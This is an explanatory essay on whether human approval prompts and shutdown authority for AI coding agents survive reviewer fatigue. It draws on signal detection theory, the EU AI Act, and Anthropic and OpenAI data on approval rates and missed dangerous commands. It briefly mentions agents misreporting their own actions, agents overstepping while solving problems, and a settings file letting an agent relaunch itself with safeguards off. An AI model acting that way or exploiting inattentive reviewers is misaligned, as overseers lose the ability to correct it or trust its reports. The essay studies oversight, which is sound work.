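# Do human approval checkpoints for autonomous agents survive sustained vigilance demands?

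## What human approval and shutdown authority ask of a person

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task in many steps with little direction. It edits files, runs commands, sends messages and sometimes spends money. Agents make mistakes, some of which are hard to undo, so the companies that build and use them commonly assign a person who can refuse an action or shut the agent down. Engineers and regulators call this human oversight, or keeping a "human in the loop". Oversight protects people only if the person responsible is still exercising judgement after a long run of acceptable requests.

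A hypothetical developer asks a coding agent to rebuild part of a payment system. Before the agent runs a command or changes a file, it shows a permission prompt, which asks the developer to allow or refuse that single step. The developer answers 200 of these in an eight-hour day, or about one every two and a half minutes. Nearly all are for routine steps, such as listing a folder, running the tests or installing a library. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, such as a command that deletes the live customer database instead of a test copy, the developer will see about one dangerous request per working week and none on about four days out of five. The developer has to spot that request among about a thousand others, and it may look much like them. These numbers are illustrative, not measured.

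### Three jobs that share a name

The developer in this example works at an approval checkpoint, where the agent must wait for a person to allow or refuse a proposed action. A reviewer who steps away for coffee only delays the project. The danger is a reviewer who clicks "yes" without reading the proposal.

Continuous watching differs from approving actions because nobody asks the watcher for a decision. A safety driver in a self-driving test car sits behind the wheel while the car drives itself, and the car carries on unless the driver notices a problem and acts, so a few seconds of inattention can be enough to miss the chance to intervene.

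On-call stop authority is the power and duty to halt a system, held by someone who is not watching it continuously. An engineer with a pager and the right to shut down a company's agents may be in a meeting or asleep when trouble starts. The engineer must hear about the problem, quickly work out what is going on, and be willing to stop something valuable on incomplete evidence, but does not have to stay vigilant for hours.

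*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework from a 2025 research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, defines oversight as monitoring plus intervening. It separates error detection, where a person decides whether to override a particular output, from handover, where a person takes control because the system has failed or reached its limits. Handover requires an up-to-date understanding of the situation, which someone on call lacks when the pager goes off. A draft European standard on human oversight, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has separate clauses for retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. The on-call engineer fits the alert-triggered group. The standard has no separate category for approving actions one by one, the form of oversight that users of coding agents know best.

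The same person often holds several of these jobs, along with another that conflicts with them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that agents send their approval requests to the user, so the user is also the overseer. The developer wants the payment system finished, and every refusal or careful reading delays that work.

### Telling danger from safety, and being willing to object

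A reviewer can approve a dangerous request because it looked no worse than a safe one, or because it looked somewhat worse and the reviewer let it through anyway. Signal detection theory distinguishes between these reasons. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) applied it to people who oversee AI in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*.

The theory models each request as having a score for how dangerous it looks to the reviewer. Dangerous requests score higher on average than safe ones, but the two groups overlap, since a harmless clean-up script can look alarming and a harmful command can look routine. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well the reviewer can tell dangerous requests from safe ones. It is the distance between the two groups' average scores, in units of the spread within each group. The criterion is the score above which the reviewer objects. Sensitivity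 and the criterion together determine the catch rate, which is the share of dangerous actions the reviewer blocks, and the false block rate, which is the share of safe actions the reviewer blocks.

Suppose the scores of safe requests are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of dangerous requests have the same distribution but with mean 2. Then d′ = 2, which is a respectable ability to tell the two apart. For a criterion c, the catch rate is the share of dangerous requests that score above c, and the false-block rate is the share of safe requests that do. At 200 requests a day, a year of 250 working days has 50,000 requests, of which 50 are dangerous.

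| Criterion | Catch rate | False-block rate | Dangerous requests caught in a year (of 50) | Safe requests blocked in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 84% | 16% | 42 | about 7,900 |
| 1.88 | 55% | 3% | 27 | about 1,500 |
| 3.00 | 16% | 0.1% | 8 | about 70 |

The reviewers in the top and bottom rows see danger equally clearly. The catch rate falls from 84% to 16% only because the reviewer in the bottom row is less ready to object.

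A reviewer has clear reasons to drift toward the higher criteria in that table. At a criterion of 1, the developer refuses 32 safe requests a day, and nearly 190 for each harmful one stopped. At a criterion of 3, the developer refuses a safe request only about once in four days, and one refusal in ten prevents harm. The developer will feel more competent at 3 than at 1, and will probably seem more competent to colleagues too.

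The slide can also be rational. A score of x is e^(2x−2) times as likely to come from a dangerous request as from a safe one. There are 999 safe requests for each dangerous one, so if a missed danger is R times as bad as a false block, the criterion that minimizes total harm is 1 + ½ ln(999/R). That criterion is 1 for someone who counts a missed danger as 999 times worse than a false block, and 3 for someone who counts it as about 18 times worse. For someone who minds the two equally it is 4.45, which catches fewer than one dangerous action in a hundred. A developer who bears every interruption but would share the blame for a lost database with many others may well settle near 3, while the company that owns the database would want a number much closer to 1. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance of AI outputs, and such targets lower R.

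The agent's wording can also shift the criterion. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares two kinds of decision support and finds that a system's recommendation affects how much evidence an analyst considers sufficient. A permission prompt resembles a recommendation because the agent proposes one action and asks the person to approve it.

A lapse, by contrast, is a moment when the person is not attending to the task at all. During a lapse at an approval checkpoint, the reviewer clicks "yes" whatever the request. If the developer keeps a criterion of 1 but lapses on 35% of prompts, the catch rate falls to 55%, the same as in the middle row of the table, while false blocks fall only to about 10%. The catch rate also falls to 55% if the developer attends throughout but dangerous requests become harder to recognise, so that their average score drops from 2 to 1.12. In that case false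 blocks stay at 16%, or rise if safe requests also start to look more suspicious.

A catch rate of 55% can have at least three explanations, each with its own remedy, and only the rate of false blocks helps to distinguish them. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) makes the same criticism of much of the research on sustained attention. For decades, researchers recorded how many targets people detected and attributed any decline to failing sensitivity, although a stricter criterion would have produced the same curve. The paper adds that false alarms don't help when they are rare from the start. If a reviewer starts the day refusing one safe request in a thousand, that rate can barely fall, so adopting an even stricter criterion looks the same as losing sensitivity.

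A high approval rate in the records of coding agents does not by itself show that a reviewer was careless. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a flawless reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests, while a reviewer who reads none of them would approve 100%.

### Five causes of poor approval

People tend to use "fatigue" for several different things that can push a reviewer toward the bottom of the table. These need different remedies, so a design that addresses one may not address the others.

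Time on task is the cause that psychologists have studied longest. The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection of rare targets as time on a monitoring task increases, and research on it goes back to Norman Mackworth's clock-watching experiments in the 1940s. The decline develops within a session, so the developer is worse at five o'clock than at nine, and a break ought to help. Skinner and Giesbrecht describe a laboratory task in which the decline appears within three minutes, so even a short session can produce it.

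Habituation is a weakening response to a signal that is repeated without consequence, such as an identical approval box shown for the two-hundredth time. It carries over from one session to the next. Mitchell and colleagues use the term "approval fatigue" for users who stop paying close attention to what they approve, but the word "fatigue" may mislead here. A well-rested developer can still dismiss the first prompt of the morning by reflex if several thousand earlier prompts led to nothing. Rest will not prevent this, but fewer prompts might, or prompts that look different when the stakes are different.

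The effect of rare danger is easily confused with the effect of repetition, because rare danger usually comes with many harmless prompts. Researchers can separate the two by keeping the number of prompts fixed and changing how many are dangerous. The formula for the criterion predicts that people will object less readily as danger becomes rarer, even if they are rested and the prompt is new to them. Developers who make an agent ten times safer therefore remove nine in ten dangerous requests, but they also give the reviewer a reason to demand more evidence before objecting to the one that remains.

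Sleepiness depends on the time of day and how long the person has been awake, and hardly on the task. It causes lapses in attention more than it makes people stricter in their judgments. It matters most for people who watch alone at night and for on-call engineers, who may have to judge a complicated failure a minute after waking. More interesting work or a better prompt may hold it off for a while, but only sleep remedies it, so managing it depends on how shifts are scheduled.

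The fifth cause is a lack of information or expertise, which can leave even an alert reviewer who reads every line unable to judge a request. In that case d′ is close to zero, so the two curves nearly coincide and the catch rate is about equal to the false-block rate at every criterion. Such a reviewer can catch 84% of dangerous requests only by refusing about 84% of safe ones.

Gaube and colleagues set out several conditions for successful oversight, which can fail at any of them. The relevant cues have to be available to the overseer, who has to notice them and interpret them correctly. The overseer then needs the authority and skill to act, and an intervention that is feasible in the time left. Attention mainly affects whether the overseer notices the cues. If an approval prompt shows a command but not which database it will reach, even an attentive reviewer lacks the information needed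 to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues give examples of experienced developers who rely too much on a coding agent when they work in an unfamiliar programming language, or who assume the agent will do what its plan says. Agents also sometimes misreport their own actions. Breaks and shorter shifts will not correct errors or omissions in the summary a reviewer relies on.

### What the EU AI Act expects

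The best-known legal requirement for human oversight is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It covers "high-risk" systems, a legal class that includes AI for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and education, and AI in certain regulated products. An ordinary coding agent is not in that class merely because it can do damage, but the boundary is unsettled. The law firm Hogan Lovells reads the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 as applying the high-risk rules to general-purpose and agentic systems whose documentation does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Under the same draft, adding a human overseer does not by itself take a system out of the class.

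According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which carries the text as amended in July 2026, providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, must build them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Providers must enable the overseer to remain aware that people may end up "automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. The overseer must also be able to "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the Act also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

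None of these rules apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since late July 2026, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

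Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how well overseers perform. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that put a system to use, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. The monitoring duty covers the AI system, and the article does not require deployers to find out what share of bad outputs their overseers catch.

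Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see a mismatch in this division of labour. The provider has the express duty to enable awareness of automation bias, but the deployer largely controls several of its likely causes, including tiredness, workload and training. They expect some providers to treat giving notice as enough, and argue that the word "effectively" in Article 14 should be read as requiring measures that actually reduce the bias. That seems the better reading, but it would be hard to enforce, because one bad approval rarely proves bias and for many decisions nobody can say for certain what the right answer was. They also warn that providers might respond by nudging overseers to object more often. In the payment-system example, that would move the developer up the table toward 84% and thousands of false blocks without making the developer any better at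 seeing danger.

Other official texts come closer to requiring results. EDPS (2025), guidance from the EU's data protection supervisor, defines effective oversight as involvement that has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. The draft standard that DIN published in August 2026 includes a clause headed "Testing for automation bias" and another on overload. The draft was open for comment until 7 October and is not binding.

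*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes regulators' choice between two ways of assessing human oversight. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has been trained, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. This is cheap, but a developer who approves everything by reflex could pass. Alternatively, someone can observe overseers at work for a set period and count how many faulty outputs they detect. This requires money, people who know how to run such studies, and enough faulty outputs to measure detection. A one-week trial on the developer's real work would contain, on average, only one dangerous request.

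## Permission prompts in coding agents

Much of the public evidence on how people answer permission prompts concerns Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic. The company has published usage figures and a large experiment. It published them while it was replacing the prompts with an automated check, so it had a commercial reason to conclude that the prompts worked poorly.

### What a prompt shows and how people turn it off

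In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network. It does not stop for a built-in list of read-only commands, such as those that list a folder or search a file. Anthropic's documentation shows an example prompt for running a project's tests. It has a title ("Bash command"), a one-line description ("Run the test suite"), the command (npm test) and a question about whether to proceed. The developer can answer yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this form; yes, and switch to auto mode; or no.

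Three of those four answers run the command, and two of the three also reduce later prompts. Refusing usually ends the agent's turn and pauses the work, unless the developer types a comment with the "no". The description also calls for some caution because the agent writes it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, explains that the company hides such descriptions from its automated check so that they cannot lead it to a bad decision. The human reviewer, however, sees the description next to the command.

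Choosing "Don't ask again" saves an allow-rule, which lets matching shell commands run without a prompt in every later session on the same project. A rule for "npm test" removes a prompt that hardly anyone needs. But a developer who saves a rule for every command that begins with "python" has approved almost anything in advance, because Python will run any program, including one the agent has just written.

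Bypass mode removes nearly all prompts. Anthropic advises people to use it only in isolated environments where the agent can't do damage, and one of the options that turns it on is named "dangerously-skip-permissions". In auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions in place of the user. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Current versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan unless a setting or an account restriction prevents it, so most Claude Code users now have to choose manual approval if they want it.

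Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. It asks for approval when it needs to do something outside the sandbox. According to OpenAI, the user can approve the action once or approve that type of action for the session. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, in which 720 of 10,000 actions would have interrupted the user under manual approval. At that rate, an agent would have to take about 2,800 actions in a day to prompt a developer 200 times.

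### Approval rates and saved rules

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May, repeats the figure and adds that approval fatigue appeared within weeks of the product's launch, and that the more prompts users saw, the less attention they paid to each. By August the company put the approval rate at 97%, which means refusals had fallen from about one prompt in 14 to one in 33.

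Anthropic does not explain the change. Users may have grown less careful, the agent may have proposed better commands, or the group of people still answering prompts may have changed after auto mode became available in March. Allow-rules should have lowered the approval rate, since they remove the prompts people approve most readily.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex, though it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe commands. The rate is weak evidence of reflexive approval, since even a flawless reviewer would approve almost everything. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, users who refuse 30 in a thousand must have some other reason for nearly all of their refusals.

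For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. 65% said that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, 54% that it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% that it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A refusal rate therefore probably measures disagreement about the work more than detection of danger.

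The same doubt applies to Anthropic's finding that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting a task, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Rejecting a plan is an ordinary way of revising it, and the button for doing so reads "No, keep planning". The 39% is good evidence that many people engage with plans. It doesn't show how many fail to read commands, because even a careful reader would find far less to object to in a routine command than in a plan for a whole task.

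Saved rules and bypass sessions are firmer evidence because they record people removing the checkpoint altogether. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had manually created an allow-rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python, which allow nearly as much. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users, which would mean nearly half had effectively allowed arbitrary commands, or only of users with rules, which would mean about a quarter had.

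At some point, 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Some of those sessions presumably ran in isolated containers, where bypassing is reasonable, but Anthropic does not say how many. In the other bypass sessions, the approval checkpoint's catch rate was close to zero however alert the developer was, because almost no prompts appeared.

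Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit at OpenAI, where a "sizable minority" of internal users let Codex run every command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. One settings file always allowed the agent to launch another Codex session with its safeguards off. They warn that frequent prompts may lead users to set permissive rules, switch to unrestricted mode, or approve requests they don't understand.

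### A dangerous command in 1,053 sessions

Anthropic measured how often people miss dangerous commands by inserting one itself. Approval rates alone cannot measure this, because nobody knows how many of the commands were dangerous. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, since only the displayed text had changed.

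The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Allowing only for chance variation, the underlying rate is between about 12% and 16%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused 6 that the check allowed.

| | Automated check blocked | Automated check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
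| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Giving both a person and the automated check a veto would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked but 5% of those it allowed, perhaps because the commands that the check missed also looked less alarming to people.

A reviewer who refused everything would score 100% on this test, so a fair comparison also needs the rate of false blocks. Anthropic reported in March that an earlier version of the automated check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees. The August account gives no such rate for the testers. They approved 86% of dangerous commands, so they seem unlikely to have refused large numbers of safe ones. The missing figure therefore probably wouldn't change the ranking, but it matters a great deal for explaining the result.

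It is harder to judge whether 13.6% would hold outside the study. The testers had no codebase or customers of their own to lose, and a person who believes that a test environment contains nothing valuable has little reason to object to a command that deletes it. In signal detection terms, a miss had almost no consequences for them, which justifies a very strict criterion for objecting. However, they may have been more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. Dangerous commands were also probably more common (one in a single session) and more obvious than in daily work. Anthropic's own incident log from March includes cases of agents overstepping while trying to help, in ways that look like reasonable problem-solving. Those are harder to spot than a clearly dangerous command.

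The testers' expertise is also unclear. They are described as professional testers in Anthropic's article but as developers in the caption of the accompanying chart, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Someone who cannot read shell commands will approve dangerous ones even when fully alert. A developer guarding a live database would very likely catch more than one danger in seven, but this experiment gives no way of estimating how many more.

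Simon Willison, a programmer who writes independently about AI tools, agrees that confirmation fatigue is real and that automated review is better than constant clicking. But he notes that the check still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he asks for more independent confirmation, chiefly of Anthropic's separate claims about resistance to hidden malicious instructions. In March, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action by hand. The August experiment does not overturn that judgement, because it did not separate careful participants from the others the vendor recruited.

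### Why did testers catch less in longer sessions?

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's block rate stayed flat. This result bears most directly on sustained vigilance, and it seems to show the feared decline.

The decline accounts for few of the misses, however. If all 1,053 testers had performed at the early rate of 17%, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143, preventing only about 36 of the 910 misses. Testers were already missing most of the commands near the start of the session, before a long run of prompts could have tired them. Habits from earlier sessions, the lack of anything at stake and an inability to judge the commands could all cause failure that early, and shorter sessions would correct none of them.

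The late figure also comes from a minority of the sample. If catch rates in the middle of sessions were between 17% and 5%, the overall rate of 13.6% implies that at most about 28% of testers met their dangerous command after 50 or more prompts. That would be roughly 300 people and 15 catches, but the group may have been far smaller. Chance is unlikely to explain a fall this large unless the late group was very small, but the 5% figure is imprecise.

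A more serious problem is that the early and late groups may have contained different kinds of people. Anthropic says only that the swap came "partway through" each session and does not report randomising its position. If the swap came after a fixed time, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts by then would be the ones who clicked fastest.

A change in the mix of testers could produce the full published decline even if each tester's attention stayed constant. For example, if careful testers always catch 20% of dangerous commands and fast clickers always catch 2%, an early group with five careful testers for every fast clicker would catch 17%. A late group with one careful tester for every five fast clickers would catch 5%. Such a large difference between the groups may be implausible, but a smaller one could still account for part of the decline. Randomizing the dangerous command's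 position within each session would not entirely solve the problem, because only testers who answer many prompts can receive a late one. The comparison has to be limited to testers who would have reached the later position.

Even if individual testers did get worse, the cause could be a stricter criterion, lapses or lower sensitivity, and we can't tell which without a false-block rate. If testers early in a session refused 3% of safe prompts, a figure borrowed from the refusal rate of ordinary Claude Code users, a catch rate of 17% implies a sensitivity (d′) of 0.93.

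| State of the tester | Catch rate | Safe prompts refused per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 17% | 30 |
| Late, with a criterion raised from 1.88 to 2.57 | 5% | 5 |
| Late, with lapses on 71% of prompts | 5% | 9 |
| Late, with d′ reduced from 0.93 to 0.24 | 5% | 30 |

The vendor may already have the data to tell these explanations apart, because the testers also answered ordinary prompts. Five thousand answers to safe prompts late in the session would include about 25 refusals if testers had become stricter, 44 if they were lapsing, and 150 if only their sensitivity had fallen. Publishing refusal counts by position in the session would do more to explain the decline than recruiting another thousand testers.

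### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. All came from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data for training and analysis. An AI model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 is something like deleting rows from a production database. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested.

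These are shares of flagged sessions, and the rate of flagging could differ between modes. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 in manual mode and 3,000 in auto mode. The manual sessions would then include 63 with serious unrequested harm and the auto mode sessions 72, reversing the ranking. The two counts would be equal if auto mode sessions were flagged about 2.6 times as often. Flagging could differ that much if an attempt blocked by the automated check was enough to flag a session, since more harmless sessions would then be flagged. Anthropic does not give the flagging rates or the number of sessions in each group.

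Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems, so people who follow that advice use manual approval for the work most likely to cause production-level harm. Because allow-rules operate in Manual mode, some of the harmful commands in "manually approved" sessions may have run without a prompt. The comparison agrees with the experiment on the direction of the effect, but it gives little idea of what would happen if a particular team switched modes.

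### Evidence from outside the companies

People can do much better than 13.6% when danger is common and the prompts are easy to understand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and shopping. In one condition, 34 participants approved or denied each of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. They blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and approved 94.1% of the necessary ones. Those averages correspond to a d′ of roughly 1.8.

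Participants made all 18 decisions in a little over two minutes, or about eight seconds per prompt, which left no time for a long decline in vigilance. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or sum of money involved. With 7 bad actions in 18, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who weighted misses and false alarms equally would set a criterion of about 1.2, compared with 4.45 when one action in a thousand is dangerous. Some of the overreach was also mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 participants allowed. They blocked 68% of the other overreaching actions. Yan's study differs from Anthropic's in too many ways to show which difference mattered, but it rules out the idea that people approve whatever an agent proposes.

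Developers' accounts of their own behaviour fall between these two results. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default (some chose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

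Skimming can be a sensible use of limited attention if developers approve test runs quickly but stop to check deletions. In the same survey, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. But this works only if they notice the unusual request at a glance, and Anthropic's testers mostly let a clearly dangerous command through even early in the session. Either the testers were a less careful group, or many developers overestimate how well they skim.

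Wu and colleagues found little sign that knowledge or general conscientiousness leads developers to review agents' actions more closely before approving them. In their survey, 64% of developers often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files to 36% for access to the internet or connected tools. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The figure was 70% among developers who knew of security or privacy incidents involving agents and 43% among those who knew of none. That gap persisted after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

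The result is a reason not to expect much from warnings alone, but it doesn't mean that warnings make people careless. Heavy reliance may both expose people to incidents and leave them less time for prompts in ways the adjustment didn't capture. More troubling, the 65 developers who worked on systems where failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more approval without close review than other developers for six of the seven action types. By contrast, developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line records of changes to a file, were less likely to approve four of the riskier kinds of action without reading them. All of these findings rest on self-reports from volunteers, and the survey cannot show whether reading diffs causes the greater care.

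Code review records follow the same people for longer, although reviewing finished code allows far more time than a permission prompt. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI agents over about seven months. A pull request is a set of code changes that a project's members examine before accepting it. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Line-level comments fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so the rise was not simply due to reviewers becoming more lenient in general.

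Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, because they would expect reviewers whose trust was justified to approve more but inspect just as closely. Comments are a poor measure of inspection, though. A reviewer who reads every line of better code will also find less to comment on, and approvals come with fewer complaints than rejections. All the agents received updates during the period, which may have improved their code, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not measure code quality directly. Their data establish that reviewers' behaviour changed with experience, but the change may have been justified.

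Other agent makers describe the problem more than they measure it. The coding-tool company Cursor now uses an automated check by default for new users. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak say one reason is that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts, but they give no figures on human reviewers. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI also name reviewer fatigue as a risk without reporting a human catch rate. Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor were introducing automated replacements for human approval, so the three companies' agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

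### From approving to watching

Experienced users still oversee agents after they stop reading prompts. New users let Claude Code approve everything in about 20% of sessions, according to the news site The Decoder. Anthropic reported in May that experienced users do so roughly twice as often but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of developers likewise said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, and 57% of those surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they watch its output and step in when needed.

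This changes the developer's job from approving actions to watching continuously, because the agent doesn't wait for an answer. Anthropic concedes that this supervision depends on users being technical and attentive enough to notice an agent going off course, and that it becomes harder as agents write more ambitious commands and people run several agents at once.

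## Laboratory studies of watch-keeping since 1948

During the Second World War, British aircrews used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. The operators were well trained and had strong reasons to pay attention, but they missed more of the blips on their screens the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and laboratory research on vigilance began with the results he published in 1948.

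### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth built a task that reproduced little of a radar watch except its monotony. In Shalev's account, *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, participants watched a six-inch pointer move around a plain white surface in equal steps, one per second, and had to report when it occasionally skipped one. Shalev reports 12 skips in 20 minutes, while io9's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* reports about 12 per half-hour, so about one step in 100 to 150 was a skip.

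*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a 1993 review for the US National Research Council, reports that detections in a two-hour watch fell by about 10% after the first half-hour and then declined more gradually. It also reports that in many later experiments at least half of the final loss came within 15 minutes, and the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes. If so, cutting a watch from two hours to one prevents little of the decline.

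Participants who took a half-hour break after their first half-hour recovered fully. Another group watched the clock while waiting for instructions by telephone. The wait made them worse overall, but their detections rose sharply when the only message came after an hour. A further group had a second display, on which an aircraft would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour. The experimenters told them to be on high alert at that point and to expect more signals, but this made no difference.

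Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the field, conclude from Mackworth's work that an interruption or feedback can reduce or remove the decline, while urging people to be especially attentive does nothing. However, the telephone message also urged people to try harder. Its difference from the danger-zone warning may have been timing, since the message interrupted the watch and the warning came in a briefing beforehand. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the interruption from that of the encouragement, but it gives little reason to expect much from telling a developer in the morning that some of the day's requests may be dangerous.

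Much shorter interruptions can also work. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, participants watched a clock-like device for double steps while pressing a button whenever a light flashed. Without interruptions, they gradually detected fewer double steps and reacted more slowly to the flashes. With a 30-second interruption every five minutes, both declines were much smaller. Such a schedule would take about 45 minutes out of an eight-hour day. A developer who answers a prompt every two and a half minutes may already get comparable interruptions from the rest of the job, which would make approving actions less prone to this decline than watching a radar screen.

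Feedback is harder to supply. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* reports an 18-minute experiment in which participants' measured sensitivity fell by 1.09 standard deviations between the first and last blocks of trials without feedback, and by 0.40 with periodic feedback. The experimenters could give feedback because they knew the right answer on every trial. In ordinary work nobody grades a developer's approvals, and a bad one may cause no visible trouble for weeks.

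### What exactly declines?

Two papers published in 1963 used signal detection theory to explain the fall in detections and reached opposite conclusions. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that participants' criterion for reporting a signal became stricter while their sensitivity held steady. Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity itself fell, even in a forced-choice task, where a participant's readiness to report a signal could not affect the score. Klein and Feltmate find it ironic that Broadbent and Gregory's participants had not shown the usual decline in detections.

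The pace of the tasks might explain the conflicting results. Participants responded about every five seconds in Mackworth and Taylor's study, but about once a minute or less in Broadbent and Gregory's. In 1965 Jane Mackworth asked people to spot occasional brighter flashes among ordinary ones, and found that sensitivity fell only when the ordinary flashes came quickly. However, Broadbent and Gregory found no loss of sensitivity in another 1965 experiment with a flash every 3.5 seconds.

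Raja Parasuraman proposed in 1979 that memory also mattered. In one task, people listened for a tone inside a burst of noise, so each sound contained everything they needed to decide. In another, they listened for a tone slightly louder than usual, so they had to remember the usual loudness. The sounds came 15 or 30 times a minute. Sensitivity fell only when the task relied on memory and the sounds came at the faster rate. In all four conditions, however, correct detections and false alarms both became rarer, as happens when people adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a signal.

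A larger review partly contradicted this account. In 1995 See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell by an average of 0.71 standard deviations. The losses appeared in many kinds of task, including slow ones. The reviewers concluded that people often do become worse at telling signals from non-signals.

Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that much of this apparent loss of sensitivity is really a shift to a stricter criterion, which is not visible in the false alarm rate when false alarms are rare from the start. They tested this by asking people to respond whenever a word named a four-legged creature. For one group, all the non-target words named commonplace objects. For another, some named creatures without four legs, which were easier to mistake for targets. When the researchers analysed all the responses together, sensitivity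 appeared to fall in both groups. When they compared the targets with only the confusable creatures, sensitivity no longer appeared to fall, but the criterion still became stricter.

The same method would suit approval checkpoints. Developers rarely refuse a routine test run, so those refusals reveal little about their judgement. Refusals of harmless commands that look alarming, such as a script that deletes temporary files, would better show whether a reviewer had become less discerning or merely more willing to approve.

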